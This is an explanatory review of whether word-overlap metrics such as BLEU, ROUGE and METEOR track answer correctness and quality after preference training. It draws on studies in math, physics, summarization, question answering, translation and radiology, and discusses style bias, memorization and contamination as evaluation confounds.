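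Preferences can teach layout in a similar way. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) trained a small add-on that adjusts a model's interpretable features to satisfy a preference objective. The add-on relied disproportionately on style and formatting features, compared with features for concepts such as honesty.

### Less varied output

Training can also raise overlap by making a model's outputs more alike. Suppose a model uses the reference's method 40% of the time, with an average overlap of 0.80, and other equally reliable methods 60% of the time, with an average overlap of 0.35. The mean is 0.53. If training makes the model use the reference's method every time, the mean rises to 0.80 and accuracy stays the same. If the model settles on one of the other methods instead, the mean falls to 0.35. Across many questions, a rise seems more likely because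 a model's most common method is often the standard one, which reference solutions also tend to use.

Du and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcing successful outputs reduces variety, while penalizing failures preserves it. But accuracy can still improve when variety falls. They examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, always choosing the most likely next token, got wrong before training and right afterwards. Before training, the model's random samples on these problems were correct 23.5% of the time, and it solved each problem at least once in 64 tries, so training had made correct answers it could already produce more likely.

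In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 answers to each training problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and rewarded whichever answer was most common, without checking whether it was right. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 27.1 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers.

When a model concentrates on its most common outputs, accuracy rises if the most common answer is usually right, and overlap rises if the most common wording is close to the reference, so either can rise without the other.

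### One language model as author and judge

Developers sometimes use one language model both to write the reference solutions and to judge the preference pairs. If that model prefers its own style, outputs in that style tend to get both a higher reward and a higher overlap score, so the covariance between the two is positive. For example, if the judge picks its own style in 70% of comparisons between equally correct outputs, then under the ideal formula, DPO with β = 0.1 would raise that style's share from 10% to 99.8%.

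There is little direct evidence for this route, because research on biased judges has focused more on length than on a judge's own wording. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on pairs where GPT-4o chose the preferred answer wrote about 200 characters more per answer than one trained to prefer whichever answer came from the larger model.

*BA-DPO* (2026) used an LLM judge to score several versions of a model with about 8 billion parameters. Average scores ranged from 4.9 to 6.7, and versions with longer outputs always scored higher. SamPO, which is meant to prevent length bias, had the longest outputs and the highest score. The higher scores could reflect better answers, longer answers or both. If the judge had also written long reference solutions, recall-based overlap scores would probably have favoured the same versions.

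### Test questions that resemble training questions

A test question may be a training question with new numbers. Suppose a training question asks how far a car travels if it accelerates from rest at 5 m/s² for 6 s. The answer is 90 metres, and the reference solution matches the one for the original car question except for the numbers. If a model memorizes this solution and repeats it for the original question, its answer is wrong but scores as high as the near-copy with 48 metres did.

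A model may even have seen the test questions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 questions from their beginnings, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. If the model also remembers published solutions, training that encourages it to recall them would raise both overlap and accuracy without making it better at new problems.

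This possibility is part of a debate about why rewards unrelated to correctness can raise accuracy. In Shao and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy on MATH-500 started at 49.4% and rose with every reward they tried:

| Reward given for | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Particular incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Nothing (random rewards) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

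A random reward has an expected covariance of zero with both overlap and correctness, so under the ideal formula neither should change. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to GRPO's limit on the size of each step. This limit can strengthen a model's existing habits even if the reward contains no information. For example, Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code without running it, and the share of outputs that do this rose from 65% to over 90%.

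The starting model answered correctly in 60.9% of outputs with code and 28.0% of outputs without it. If both rates stayed the same, always writing code would raise accuracy by 11.5 percentage points. More frequent code can therefore explain at most about half of the gain from random rewards, unless accuracy within each group also improved.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such training makes the model retrieve memorized answers instead of reasoning. Qwen-Math models are also very sensitive to prompt format. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that this can substantially change their accuracy before training, and therefore the apparent gain.

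These explanations can all be partly right. On AIME 2025, a competition whose questions appeared after the models' training data ended, correct rewards clearly did better than the others, which changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

### Training that raises correctness

According to the "superficial alignment hypothesis", proposed in 2023, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in its initial training, and later tuning mainly teaches it which format to use. Later work on reward training supports a weaker version, in which format often changes first but correctness can improve too.

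One way to separate learning the format from learning to solve problems is to compare a reward for format alone with a reward for correct answers. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), a format reward did as well as a correctness reward for about the first 15 training steps and then levelled off. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found that a format reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 by about 29 percentage points. A correctness reward with a well-chosen example produced a larger gain, and accuracy kept rising on some tests after the share of boxed answers had stopped growing.

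Longer training also helps. Du and colleagues continued their GRPO run for 2,000 steps after it seemed to have reached a plateau, and accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Shao and colleagues found that OLMo2, a model from a different family, improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers. It stayed roughly where it started when rewarded randomly or for incorrect answers, so it is a better test of what a model can learn from a correctness reward.

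Preference pairs can also target correctness if the two answers have the same style. Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2025), in *PORT*, used individual steps from GSM8K's reference solutions as the preferred answers. To make the rejected answers, they replaced each digit with a random one, so "5 × 8 = 40 dollars" might become "3 × 1 = 72 dollars". The two versions have the same words, layout and number of characters, so a preference for the reference's style wouldn't favor either one.

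Each model was first tuned on the correct steps alone, then trained with DPO on the pairs. AQuA, a set of algebra questions, was not used in this training.

| Accuracy | Falcon2-11B, GSM8K | Falcon2-11B, AQuA | Mistral-7B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.7% | 31.5% | 38.5% |
| After tuning on the correct steps | 55.4% | 30.7% | 39.1% |
| After DPO on the pairs | 58.9% | 35.0% | 42.7% |

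The correct steps alone brought almost no improvement, even though they contained all the wording of the references. Most of the gain came from the contrast in digits. The AQuA result is less certain than the others, because 4.3 points on 254 questions is only 11 more right answers. Random digits are fairly obvious errors, so these pairs probably teach a model to copy and combine numbers correctly more than to choose a sound method. Accuracy on a set of science questions stayed about the same.

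Lahlou and colleagues also tried rejected steps that weaker models had written, again with the digits replaced. These differed from the references in wording as well as numbers. Falcon2-11B reached only 53.7% on GSM8K with steps from Gemma-2B and 56.1% with steps from Llama-7B. This fits the theory in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) that DPO learns any feature whose average differs between preferred and rejected answers, even if it has nothing to do with quality.

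The improvement from digit corruption would barely change overlap scores. Using the numbers in the worked example, Falcon2-11B's 3.5-point gain from DPO on GSM8K would raise mean overlap by less than 0.002.

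## What did one physics study find when it measured both overlap and correctness?

The physics study by Anand and colleagues reports both overlap scores and counts of right answers for some of the same models. Its best model solved more problems after preference training. But across the eight settings with both measures, the overlap metric METEOR poorly predicted which setting produced more right answers.

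### The data and the rankings

The questions came from PhyQA, a set of about 9,500 problems with step-by-step solutions. The researchers took problems from textbooks and created more from them by substitution and paraphrasing. Anand and colleagues used a random 70% of the problems for training.

The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on five models with 7 billion parameters each: LLaMA-2, Mistral, WizardMath, MetaMath and LLeMMA. GPT-4 then ranked six answers to each question: the textbook solution and one answer each from LLaMA-2, WizardMath, Mistral, MAmmoTH and Google's Gemini. The researchers paired the first with the sixth, the second with the fifth and the third with the fourth, which made 24,300 pairs.

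Besides DPO and PPO, the study tested ReMax, which used the same reward model as PPO but is designed to need less memory and time.

The researchers put human rankings in GPT-4's prompt to show it how a person would rank answers. The ranking they print is about the energy equivalent of 252.5 grams of mass, which is 2.27 × 10¹⁶ joules by E = mc².

| Human rank | Energy given (joules) | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
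| 1 | 2.27 × 10¹⁴ | no |
| 2 | 1.92 × 10¹⁰ | no |
| 3 | 2.27 × 10¹⁶ | yes |
| 4 | 2.27 × 10¹⁶ | yes |

The human ranker praised clear explanations and discussion of different types of energy, and didn't mention that the top two answers were wrong. Pairing these four answers the way the study paired its six would put a wrong answer above a right one in both pairs. The other examples in the prompt may have been better, but this one taught GPT-4 to rank presentation above correctness.

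### METEOR and right answers

Anand and colleagues calculated overlap scores for all five models. They counted right answers only for LLaMA-2 and Mistral, on a random sample of 100 questions, and left out LLaMA-2's ReMax version. The table also includes Recall, a prompting method they don't describe.

| Model | Setting | METEOR | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | BERTScore | Right answers (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
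| LLaMA-2 | SFT | 28.09 | 8.37 | 2.97 | 76.87 | 9 |
| LLaMA-2 | DPO | 35.64 | 18.74 | 7.49 | 80.19 | 10 |
| LLaMA-2 | PPO | 39.32 | 7.10 | 5.33 | 82.48 | 18 |
| LLaMA-2 | Recall | 23.82 | 21.00 | 7.20 | 74.16 | 14 |
| Mistral | SFT | 25.53 | 6.58 | 2.74 | 77.08 | 21 |
| Mistral | DPO | 29.94 | 13.79 | 4.15 | 77.42 | 22 |
| Mistral | PPO | 58.67 | 40.04 | 32.81 | 87.49 | 38 |
| Mistral | Recall | 20.19 | 10.06 | 3.59 | 73.10 | 16 |

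Across the eight settings, the rank correlation between a metric's score and the number of right answers is 0.50 for BERTScore, 0.38 for METEOR, 0.17 for BLEU-4 and 0.12 for BLEU-1. None of these is statistically significant at the 5% level, which would take a correlation of about 0.74 with only eight settings. In 10 of the 28 pairs of settings, the one with the higher METEOR score had fewer right answers.

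The ordinary correlation between METEOR and right answers is much higher, at 0.72, but it falls to −0.07 without one setting, Mistral-PPO.

METEOR tracks correctness better within each model than between models. For both LLaMA-2 and Mistral, it ranks SFT, DPO and PPO in the same order as the number of correct answers does. This is the study's best evidence in METEOR's favour, although SFT and DPO differ by only one correct answer in each model. But after SFT, Mistral solved more than twice as many problems as LLaMA-2 and had a lower METEOR score.

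DPO raised LLaMA-2's METEOR score by 27% over SFT, from 28.09 to 35.64, but the number of right answers only went from 9 to 10. The untuned LLaMA-2 had scored 36.65, so DPO only recovered most of what SFT had lost. The study doesn't report how many answers the untuned models got right with ordinary prompts, so it can't show whether SFT and DPO together made either model more accurate. With recall prompting, which presumably involved no tuning, LLaMA-2 got 14 answers right, more than with SFT or DPO, but had the lowest METEOR score of its four settings.

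The conclusion also depends on which overlap score is used. PPO doubled LLaMA-2's right answers from 9 to 18, and METEOR and BERTScore both rose, but BLEU-1 fell from 8.37 to 7.10. On BLEU-1, PPO was the worst of the four LLaMA-2 settings and Recall was the best. Extra text in the PPO outputs could explain the disagreement, since it lowers BLEU's precision but has little effect on METEOR, which mostly measures recall.

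### How much of Mistral's gain was correctness?

The strongest evidence that training worked comes from Mistral, which answered 38 of 100 questions correctly after PPO, compared with 21 after SFT. Treating the two samples as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 29 points for this 17-point gain, so a real improvement is likely. LLaMA-2 gained 9 points with PPO, with an interval from just below 0 to 18. The models apparently answered the same questions, so a paired test would be more suitable, but the paper doesn't give the question-level results needed for one.

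The overlap scores rose by more than the extra right answers can easily explain. METEOR more than doubled and BLEU-4 rose twelvefold. Suppose that all of Mistral-PPO's right answers matched their references perfectly and scored 100. If the 100 questions are typical of the whole test set, the average score of its wrong answers would be

$$\frac{58.67-0.38\times100}{0.62}\approx33$$

This is already higher than 25.53, the SFT model's average over all its answers, right and wrong. If the right answers averaged a more realistic 80, the wrong ones averaged about 46. So Mistral's wrong answers had probably become much more like the references too.

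The BLEU scores also show what kind of likeness increased. BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 differ only in whether they include 4-grams, so one can work back to the 4-gram precision, here still multiplied by the brevity penalty:

$$\mathrm{BP}\cdot p_4=\frac{(\text{BLEU-4})^4}{(\text{BLEU-3})^3}$$

Dividing this by BLEU-1 (the brevity penalty times the single-word precision) cancels the penalty and leaves the 4-gram precision as a share of the single-word precision. A high share means the matching words mostly occur in long runs.

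| Model | SFT | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | 14% | 17% | 55% |
| Mistral | 18% | 10% | 70% |

These figures assume that the study used the standard BLEU formula over the whole test set, but a different way of averaging would not easily explain such a large contrast. After PPO, both models shared long stretches of wording with the references. Anand and colleagues noticed that Mistral-PPO's four BLEU scores were similar, and took this as a sign of close alignment between predicted and target words. One would also expect similar scores from a model that had learned the references' stock phrases.

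Overlap scores penalize most of the remaining errors very little. Of Mistral-PPO's 62 wrong answers, 35 had computation errors, 10 were based on a misunderstanding of the problem, 9 lacked the right concept, and 8 had the right concept but the wrong equation. A solution that follows the reference's steps but miscalculates the result keeps nearly all its overlap, as the car solution that ended in 48 metres did.

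### Why the wording may have moved closer

Anand and colleagues did not test why overlap rose so much, so any explanation is an inference from the study's design. They do not report where GPT-4 ranked the textbook solution, but if it was usually near the top, the reward model would have learned to give that style higher scores.

The printed examples fit this explanation. The textbook solution to a circuit problem starts with the result, "4.07e-02 H", and then explains the method. The models' candidate answers start with phrases such as "let's think step-by-step". In a separate example, the answers from Mistral's PPO and ReMax versions, which shared a reward model, both start with the result, while the DPO answer works towards it. This is only one question, however.

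A preference for textbook style can't be the whole explanation, because DPO used the same preference pairs but raised Mistral's METEOR score by only 4 points. PPO's effect also varied by model, from under 1 point for WizardMath to 33 for Mistral.

Shared templates may have contributed as well. PhyQA draws on two earlier datasets from the same group. *Multimodal Systems For Scientific and Educational Applications*, a doctoral thesis (Anand, 2024), describes how one of them grew from 766 questions to 7,983, an average of about ten versions per question. If every question had ten versions and the 70% split was made without keeping them together, a test question would have about six of its nine other versions in the training set. The real number must vary, because the group expanded only selected questions.

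*MM-PhyQA* (2024) describes how such versions were made for a related dataset of questions with pictures. The researchers changed the numbers and used Python functions to calculate the new answers. They also had ChatGPT reword the questions and explanations, partly to prevent models from memorizing patterns. Rewording makes the versions less alike, but a model trained on several of them may still have learned which formula and phrases to use.

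Anand and colleagues don't mention keeping versions of the same question on the same side of the split. They also write that the preference data came from the training portion, but that portion would be 70% of 9,500, or 6,650 questions, fewer than the 8,100 they ranked. Either one of these figures is wrong or some test questions were in the preference data along with their textbook solutions.

Templates alone don't explain why SFT, which trained directly on the textbook solutions, lowered the METEOR scores of all five models. The SFT models may have kept writing after finishing the solution, which would add many unmatched words. In that case, PPO could have raised overlap partly by training Mistral to stop when the solution was complete. The paper doesn't report output lengths, which would help test this.

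### The reasoning score

Mistral-PPO's reasoning score of 0.74 seems high for a model that got only 38 of 100 answers right. Human graders awarded the score for six skills:

| Skill | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant context and constraints | 0.15 |
| Working out what the problem asks | 0.20 |
| Setting up equations (0.10) and calculating correctly (0.15) | 0.25 |
| Logical flow | 0.15 |
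| Conceptual understanding | 0.15 |
| Detecting errors | 0.10 |

A solution that goes wrong only in its arithmetic can therefore score 0.85. If all 38 right solutions got full marks, the wrong ones averaged 0.58. Partial credit is reasonable for a score meant to measure reasoning, and the score doesn't depend on shared wording. But the study reports it only for Mistral-PPO. Without a score for the SFT version to compare it with, the 0.74 isn't evidence that preference training improved the model's reasoning.

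It is also unclear how many of the 38 right answers had sound reasoning. According to the paper's text, Mistral-PPO gave correct answers for the wrong reasons 10% of the time. The table has no such category. It lists 38 solutions as "Perfect" and divides the other 62 among four types of error. If the 10 are among the 38, only 28 solutions were both correct and soundly reasoned. The 10% figure may instead be a mistaken description of the 10 solutions classed as misunderstanding the problem. At least one correct answer did have faulty reasoning, since the solution in the acceleration example garbled the chain rule.

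### How other physics studies measure gains

A companion study from the same group, *MM-PhyRLHF* (Kapuriya, Kirtani and colleagues, 2024), does not provide a second comparison because it reports accuracy only for supervised tuning. The researchers built 8,000 preference pairs for physics questions with pictures, using Gemini Pro to rank the answers. They planned to test three versions of the training data with and without preference training, but left the preference-training results to future work.

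*Reason, Reward, Refine* cites the study by Anand and colleagues and shares its senior author, Rajiv Ratn Shah. It reports no overlap scores. Its main measure is final-answer accuracy, averaged here over five physics benchmarks:

| Model | Step-by-step prompting | SFT | DPO | Step-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.1% | 41.0% | 40.7% | 58.5% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 32.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 53.9% |
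| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 44.8% | 44.0% | 44.1% | 64.4% |
| Phi 3.5 Mini 3.8B | 50.5% | 51.0% | 52.1% | 61.5% |

DPO changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.1 percentage points compared with SFT. This is close to the result of the earlier study, in which LLaMA-2 and Mistral each got one more answer right out of 100 after DPO, while their METEOR scores rose by 27% and 17% respectively.

In the step-level method, OpenAI's GPT-4o compares the model's solution with a reference solution and identifies the first wrong step. The reward is that step's number divided by one more than the total number of steps, so a seven-step solution that first goes wrong at step 4 gets 4/8, or 0.5. GPT-4o then gives feedback on the error, and the model revises its solution.

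Human analysis of the wrong answers showed that the types of errors changed, which accuracy doesn't measure. On one benchmark, the share of Qwen's wrong answers that misapplied a physics concept rose from 38.6% with prompting alone to 83.9% after DPO. These results come from single training runs, and the researchers did not check the training data for reworded test questions.

Yang (2026), in *Physics-R1*, did make that check. A search for shared 5-grams found no overlap between three public physics training sets and six sets of test problems. Yang then used embeddings to find similar questions and an LLM judge to examine them, and found 134 near-duplicates in one of the training sets. Yang defined a near-duplicate as "a paraphrase or numeric variation of the same problem", which closely matches how PhyQA's makers expanded their dataset.

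After removing such duplicates, Yang trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for anything else. Accuracy on 500 held-out olympiad problems rose by 18.3 percentage points, averaged over three training runs. An LLM judge graded the answers. Switching to another judge changed some scores by up to 37 points, but the trained model still beat its starting model in every comparison.

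*Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* generates its training questions from simulated scenes rather than textbook templates. Its reinforcement learning uses no real-world question–answer pairs, so a gain on real exam problems can't come from textbook wording learned at that stage.

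## Can overlap scores also hide real gains?

Overlap scores can stay flat or fall when training improves a model's answers but moves their wording away from the references. In the earlier worked example, a model with 30% accuracy and 60% of its outputs in the reference's style scores 0.675. If training doubles its accuracy but leaves only 10% of its outputs in that style, the score drops to 0.390.

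Such a drop is most likely when the starting model has learned from the references. Supervised tuning teaches it to imitate their wording, so preference training can lower the overlap much more than it can raise it.

Rewording alone can greatly lower an overlap score. When *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation* (2025) paraphrased translations but kept their sentence structure, BLEU fell to slightly less than half its original value. LLM judges generally scored the paraphrases higher than the originals, though this may only reflect a bias toward text that a language model has reworded.

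### Summaries trained on human feedback

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained OpenAI models to summarize Reddit posts. The starting models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, learned to imitate the references, which were short summaries by the people who wrote the posts. The researchers then collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries, trained reward models on them, and tuned the starting models with PPO.

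Labellers preferred the smaller feedback model's summaries to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The larger feedback model won about 70% of its comparisons with the references, or 65% after correcting for length. Length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

ROUGE scores did not reflect this improvement. In the human evaluation, the models always chose the most likely next token, and with that setting the feedback models scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the supervised ones. With more random sampling they scored higher, so the direction of the change depended on the sampling setting. Even a perfect ROUGE score wouldn't have revealed the gain, because a summary identical to the reference can only tie with it, while the larger feedback model's summaries usually beat the reference.

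The researchers also tested whether the better of two summaries by the same model got the higher ROUGE score. The table shows how often each measure agreed with a labeller's choice. Guessing would agree 50% of the time.

| Measure | 1.3B supervised | 6.7B supervised | 6.7B human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 57.7% | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Length alone | 54.4% | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% |
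| Another labeller | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% |

ROUGE predicted labellers' preferences weakly on the supervised model's summaries and no better than chance on the feedback model's. But the feedback model's summaries were also harder to judge, since labellers agreed with each other less often. On the 6.7B supervised model's summaries, ROUGE's agreement with labellers exceeded chance by about a third as much as labellers' agreement with each other did. At that ratio, ROUGE would have agreed with labellers about 53% of the time on the feedback model's summaries. The actual figure is less than two standard errors below that, so much of ROUGE's decline may have occurred because the summaries being compared were closer in quality. The reward model's agreement with labellers was still 12 points above chance on the same summaries.

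Best-of-N sampling is another way to test a metric. The model writes N summaries of the same post, the metric scores them, and the experimenter keeps the highest-scoring one. The model doesn't change, but a larger N selects more strongly for whatever the metric measures. Stiennon and colleagues tried values of N up to 2,048 with the 1.3B supervised model. As N grew, the quality of the chosen summaries peaked earlier with ROUGE than with the reward models, and at a substantially lower level, even though ROUGE had access to the reference summary and the reward models did not.

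On news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, ROUGE scored the feedback models above the supervised models that had also trained only on Reddit, as people did. But it gave much higher scores to models tuned on the news references. People rated one of these models only slightly higher than the larger feedback model (5.40 versus 5.25 out of 7), even though the feedback model's summaries were only about 60% as long.

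### News summaries that readers preferred

*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) found a larger conflict between overlap and readers' choices. It compared three models: a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions; BRIO, tuned on reference summaries; and T0, trained on many tasks that included news summarization. For each of 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles, three readers each chose the best of the three summaries.

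| Articles | Model | Chosen as best | ROUGE-L | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | GPT-3 | 58% | 24.7 | 3.8 | 0.858 |
| CNN | BRIO | 36% | 31.4 | 6.6 | 0.864 |
| CNN | T0 | 8% | 28.5 | 5.9 | 0.859 |
| BBC | GPT-3 | 57% | 20.6 | 2.2 | 0.869 |
| BBC | BRIO | 20% | 41.0 | 10.6 | 0.901 |
| BBC | T0 | 30% | 35.8 | 8.0 | 0.896 |

Readers clearly preferred GPT-3's summaries, yet those summaries scored lowest on all three overlap metrics for both news sources. The readers judged summaries of articles from 2022, which GPT-3 was unlikely to have seen in training, while the scores come from 500 older articles per source that already had reference summaries. This difference matters most for the BBC, because BRIO was trained on BBC articles with the first sentence removed. On about 30% of the new, complete articles, it produced very poor summaries that the researchers had to replace.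 The CNN comparison doesn't have this problem.

T0 had been trained on three of the study's four news datasets, and it had higher ROUGE-L scores than GPT-3 on those three. On the fourth, GPT-3 scored slightly higher, 22.2 to T0's 21.4. Training on a dataset's references therefore seems to raise a model's score on that dataset, whatever readers think of the summaries.

The reference summaries were often poor. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers preferred the first three sentences of a CNN or *Daily Mail* article to its reference summary. They then examined 20 cases with a large difference between the two. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, often because its writer assumed that readers had seen the headline. In 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. A better summary would have to differ from such a reference.

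### Right answers that word matching rejects

Overlap scores can be far off in question answering, where there is a correct answer to find. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) checked by hand the answers that 12 systems gave to 301 questions from NQ-Open. They compared their judgements with exact match, which accepts only answers on the reference list, and with F1, which scores shared words. One of the systems was OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was trained on preferences.

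| System | Exact match | Word F1 | Correct by human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6% | 27.5 | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9% | 50.5 | 75.8% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 62.6 | 73.1% |
| DPR | 45.9% | 52.3 | 58.8% |

Without examples in its prompt, InstructGPT scored 33 points lower on exact match than DPR, an older system that copies its answers from retrieved passages, but its share of correct answers was 13 points higher. With examples, InstructGPT answered the most questions correctly of all 12 systems, though only about eight more than EMDR².

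The researchers judged the answers themselves, without knowing which system had produced each one. They accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. About half restated a reference answer in different words. Others gave a valid item that the reference list had left out, or a date that was more specific or less specific than the reference. In some cases the reference was wrong.

Kamalloo and colleagues also used questions from a 2002 competition whose reference answers are text patterns that allow some variation in wording. When answers were scored against these patterns, the best system from 2002 still beat every modern model they tested. Human judges scored both versions of InstructGPT 2 to 3 points higher than that system.

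The problem persisted with later models. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), word matching scored GPT-4 at 62% and Bing Chat at 65% on Google questions, while people judged about 80% of their answers correct. Word matching placed these two models first, but its overall ranking differed considerably from the human one.

### Translations better than their references

In machine translation, many improvements may now lead away from the references. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024) found that strong models' translations could score higher than human references on metrics that compare a translation only with its source text. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined human annotations from an annual translation competition. A human reference ranked first for five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but for none of three pairs in 2024. The pairs vary from year to year, but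 English–German appears in all three years. Its references ranked first and third in 2022, first in 2023, and sixth and ninth in 2024.

Reward training can lower BLEU sharply without making translations noticeably worse. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) used BLEURT as the reward because it is trained partly on human ratings. On Japanese–English, BLEU fell from 28.8 to 20.8. Human raters thought the trained model conveyed the meaning better in 26% of comparisons and the starting model did in 29%, with ties in the rest. Across three language pairs, the trained models left out less of the source's content, but this could be chance, since there were only about 50 comparisons per pair. The researchers also inspected 40 translations whose BLEURT scores had risen sharply while BLEU fell, and judged 25 to be better, 10 similar and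 5 worse.

*Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2020) gives clearer evidence from a larger human evaluation. It tuned the same system once on standard references and once on paraphrased ones. The version tuned on standard references scored 5.2 BLEU points higher, but people who rated 1,000 sentences judged the other version's translations better.

A fall in BLEU alone doesn't show that a model has improved. *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (2026) reports lower BLEU for a translator trained by reinforcement learning than for supervised models. It attributes the gap to supervised tuning, which favours the references' wording. That is plausible, but the paper's evidence of better quality comes mainly from the metric COMET and LLM judges, and the translator was trained to score well on both.

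Overlap can also rise when the reward doesn't use references. In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026), GRPO raised chrF++, which counts shared words and runs of characters, by 0.4 points for Polish and 3.9 for Traditional Chinese. Better translations may have contained more of the references' words because they had fewer errors.

### Near-zero scores in radiology

In a study of chest X-ray reports, all seven models had overlap scores too low to indicate much about quality. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification*, compared the models' reports with radiologists' reports. On a scale from 0 to 1, BLEU ranged from 0.002 to 0.021 and ROUGE-L from 0.04 to 0.17.

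The researchers attribute this partly to clinically equivalent phrases with different wording, such as "blunted costophrenic angle" and "trace pleural effusion", which share no words. The first describes the loss of a sharp corner at the base of the lung on the image, and the second describes a small amount of fluid that commonly causes it. Elsewhere the paper treats the step from the first to the second as reasoning, so the phrases are closely related but not strictly interchangeable. Overlap scores would still give no credit for the connection.

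Singh and colleagues then checked the reports' logic without using references. A language model turned each report's findings into logical statements, and a solver tested which diagnoses followed from them under rules that clinicians had reviewed. Soundness is the share of a model's stated diagnoses that follow from its own findings. Completeness is the share of implied diagnoses that the model states.

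| Model | ROUGE-L | Soundness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 0.172 | 0.956 | 0.910 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.126 | 0.981 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.044 | 0.994 | 0.874 |

Qwen had the lowest overlap and the highest soundness. Across all seven models, ROUGE-L has a rank correlation of −0.50 with soundness and 0.57 with completeness, but neither correlation is statistically significant with so few models. Soundness and completeness measure only internal consistency, so a model that misreads the X-ray and then reasons correctly from its mistake can get full marks.

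Near-zero overlap shows that a model's wording differs from the references, but not why. The reports could be correct paraphrases, much shorter or longer than the references, or wrong. The study also doesn't compare models before and after training, so it can't show that overlap missed an improvement. Showing this would require a separate measure of quality, such as the human judgements in the summarization and question-answering studies.

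Krishnappa and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from similarly low scores in their February study of Reddit questions. All four models had BLEU-4 scores below 1%, and the 20-billion-parameter model scored no higher than the models with 7 to 8 billion. The researchers took this as a challenge to the assumption that larger models perform better, at least as measured by word overlap. But the larger model could have given better answers that were worded differently from the reference answers.

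### When the models change

How well overlap ranks a group of models depends on how style and accuracy vary together within that group. In the worked example, where s is the share of outputs in the reference's style, the covariance between mean overlap m and accuracy a across models is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(m,a)=0.60\operatorname{Cov}(s,a)+0.05\operatorname{Var}(a)$$

If the more accurate models also write more like the references, both terms are positive and overlap ranks the models fairly well. If they write less like the references, the first term is negative, and it outweighs the second if a 12-point gain in accuracy typically comes with a drop of more than one point in the share of reference-style outputs.

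A rise or fall in overlap after preference training therefore does not reliably show whether the model improved, even if the metric ranked earlier models correctly. Goyal and colleagues note that researchers had trusted differences of five or more ROUGE points because these agreed with human preferences for older systems. On CNN articles, GPT-3 scored almost seven points below BRIO, but readers preferred GPT-3.

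The same problem can affect metrics that don't use references. Goyal and colleagues tested several, and none matched readers' ranking of the three models for both news sources. The metrics' developers had tested them on older models, which made different kinds of errors. *The illusion of a perfect metric* describes a similar pattern across many metrics, which often correlate with human judgements when introduced but do so inconsistently or not at all in later studies.

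*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) extends this warning to LLM judges, since testing a judge on one generation of systems can't show that it will recognize the best systems of the next. The paper recommends collecting outputs from recent systems, getting new judgements of them, and repeating the validation.

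## What happens when overlap is itself the training reward?

Training a model on an overlap score tends to raise that score, because a reward's covariance with itself can't be negative. The effect on output quality has varied a lot. In the late 2010s, training summarizers on ROUGE made their summaries hard to read, but in 2025, chat models trained on BLEU came close to those trained with a reward model.

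### Summarizers trained on ROUGE

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, started with a model that had learned to predict each next word of the reference summaries for CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. They then trained it further with ROUGE-L as the reward. For each article, the model wrote one summary yˢ by random sampling and another, ŷ, by always choosing the most likely word. Training minimized

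$$L_{\text{RL}}=\big(r(\hat y)-r(y^s)\big)\sum_t\log p(y^s_t\mid y^s_{<t},x)$$

where r is the ROUGE-L score and x is the article. If the sampled summary scores higher, the bracket is negative and its words become more likely. If it scores lower, they become less likely. Fluency affects this loss only as far as it affects ROUGE-L.

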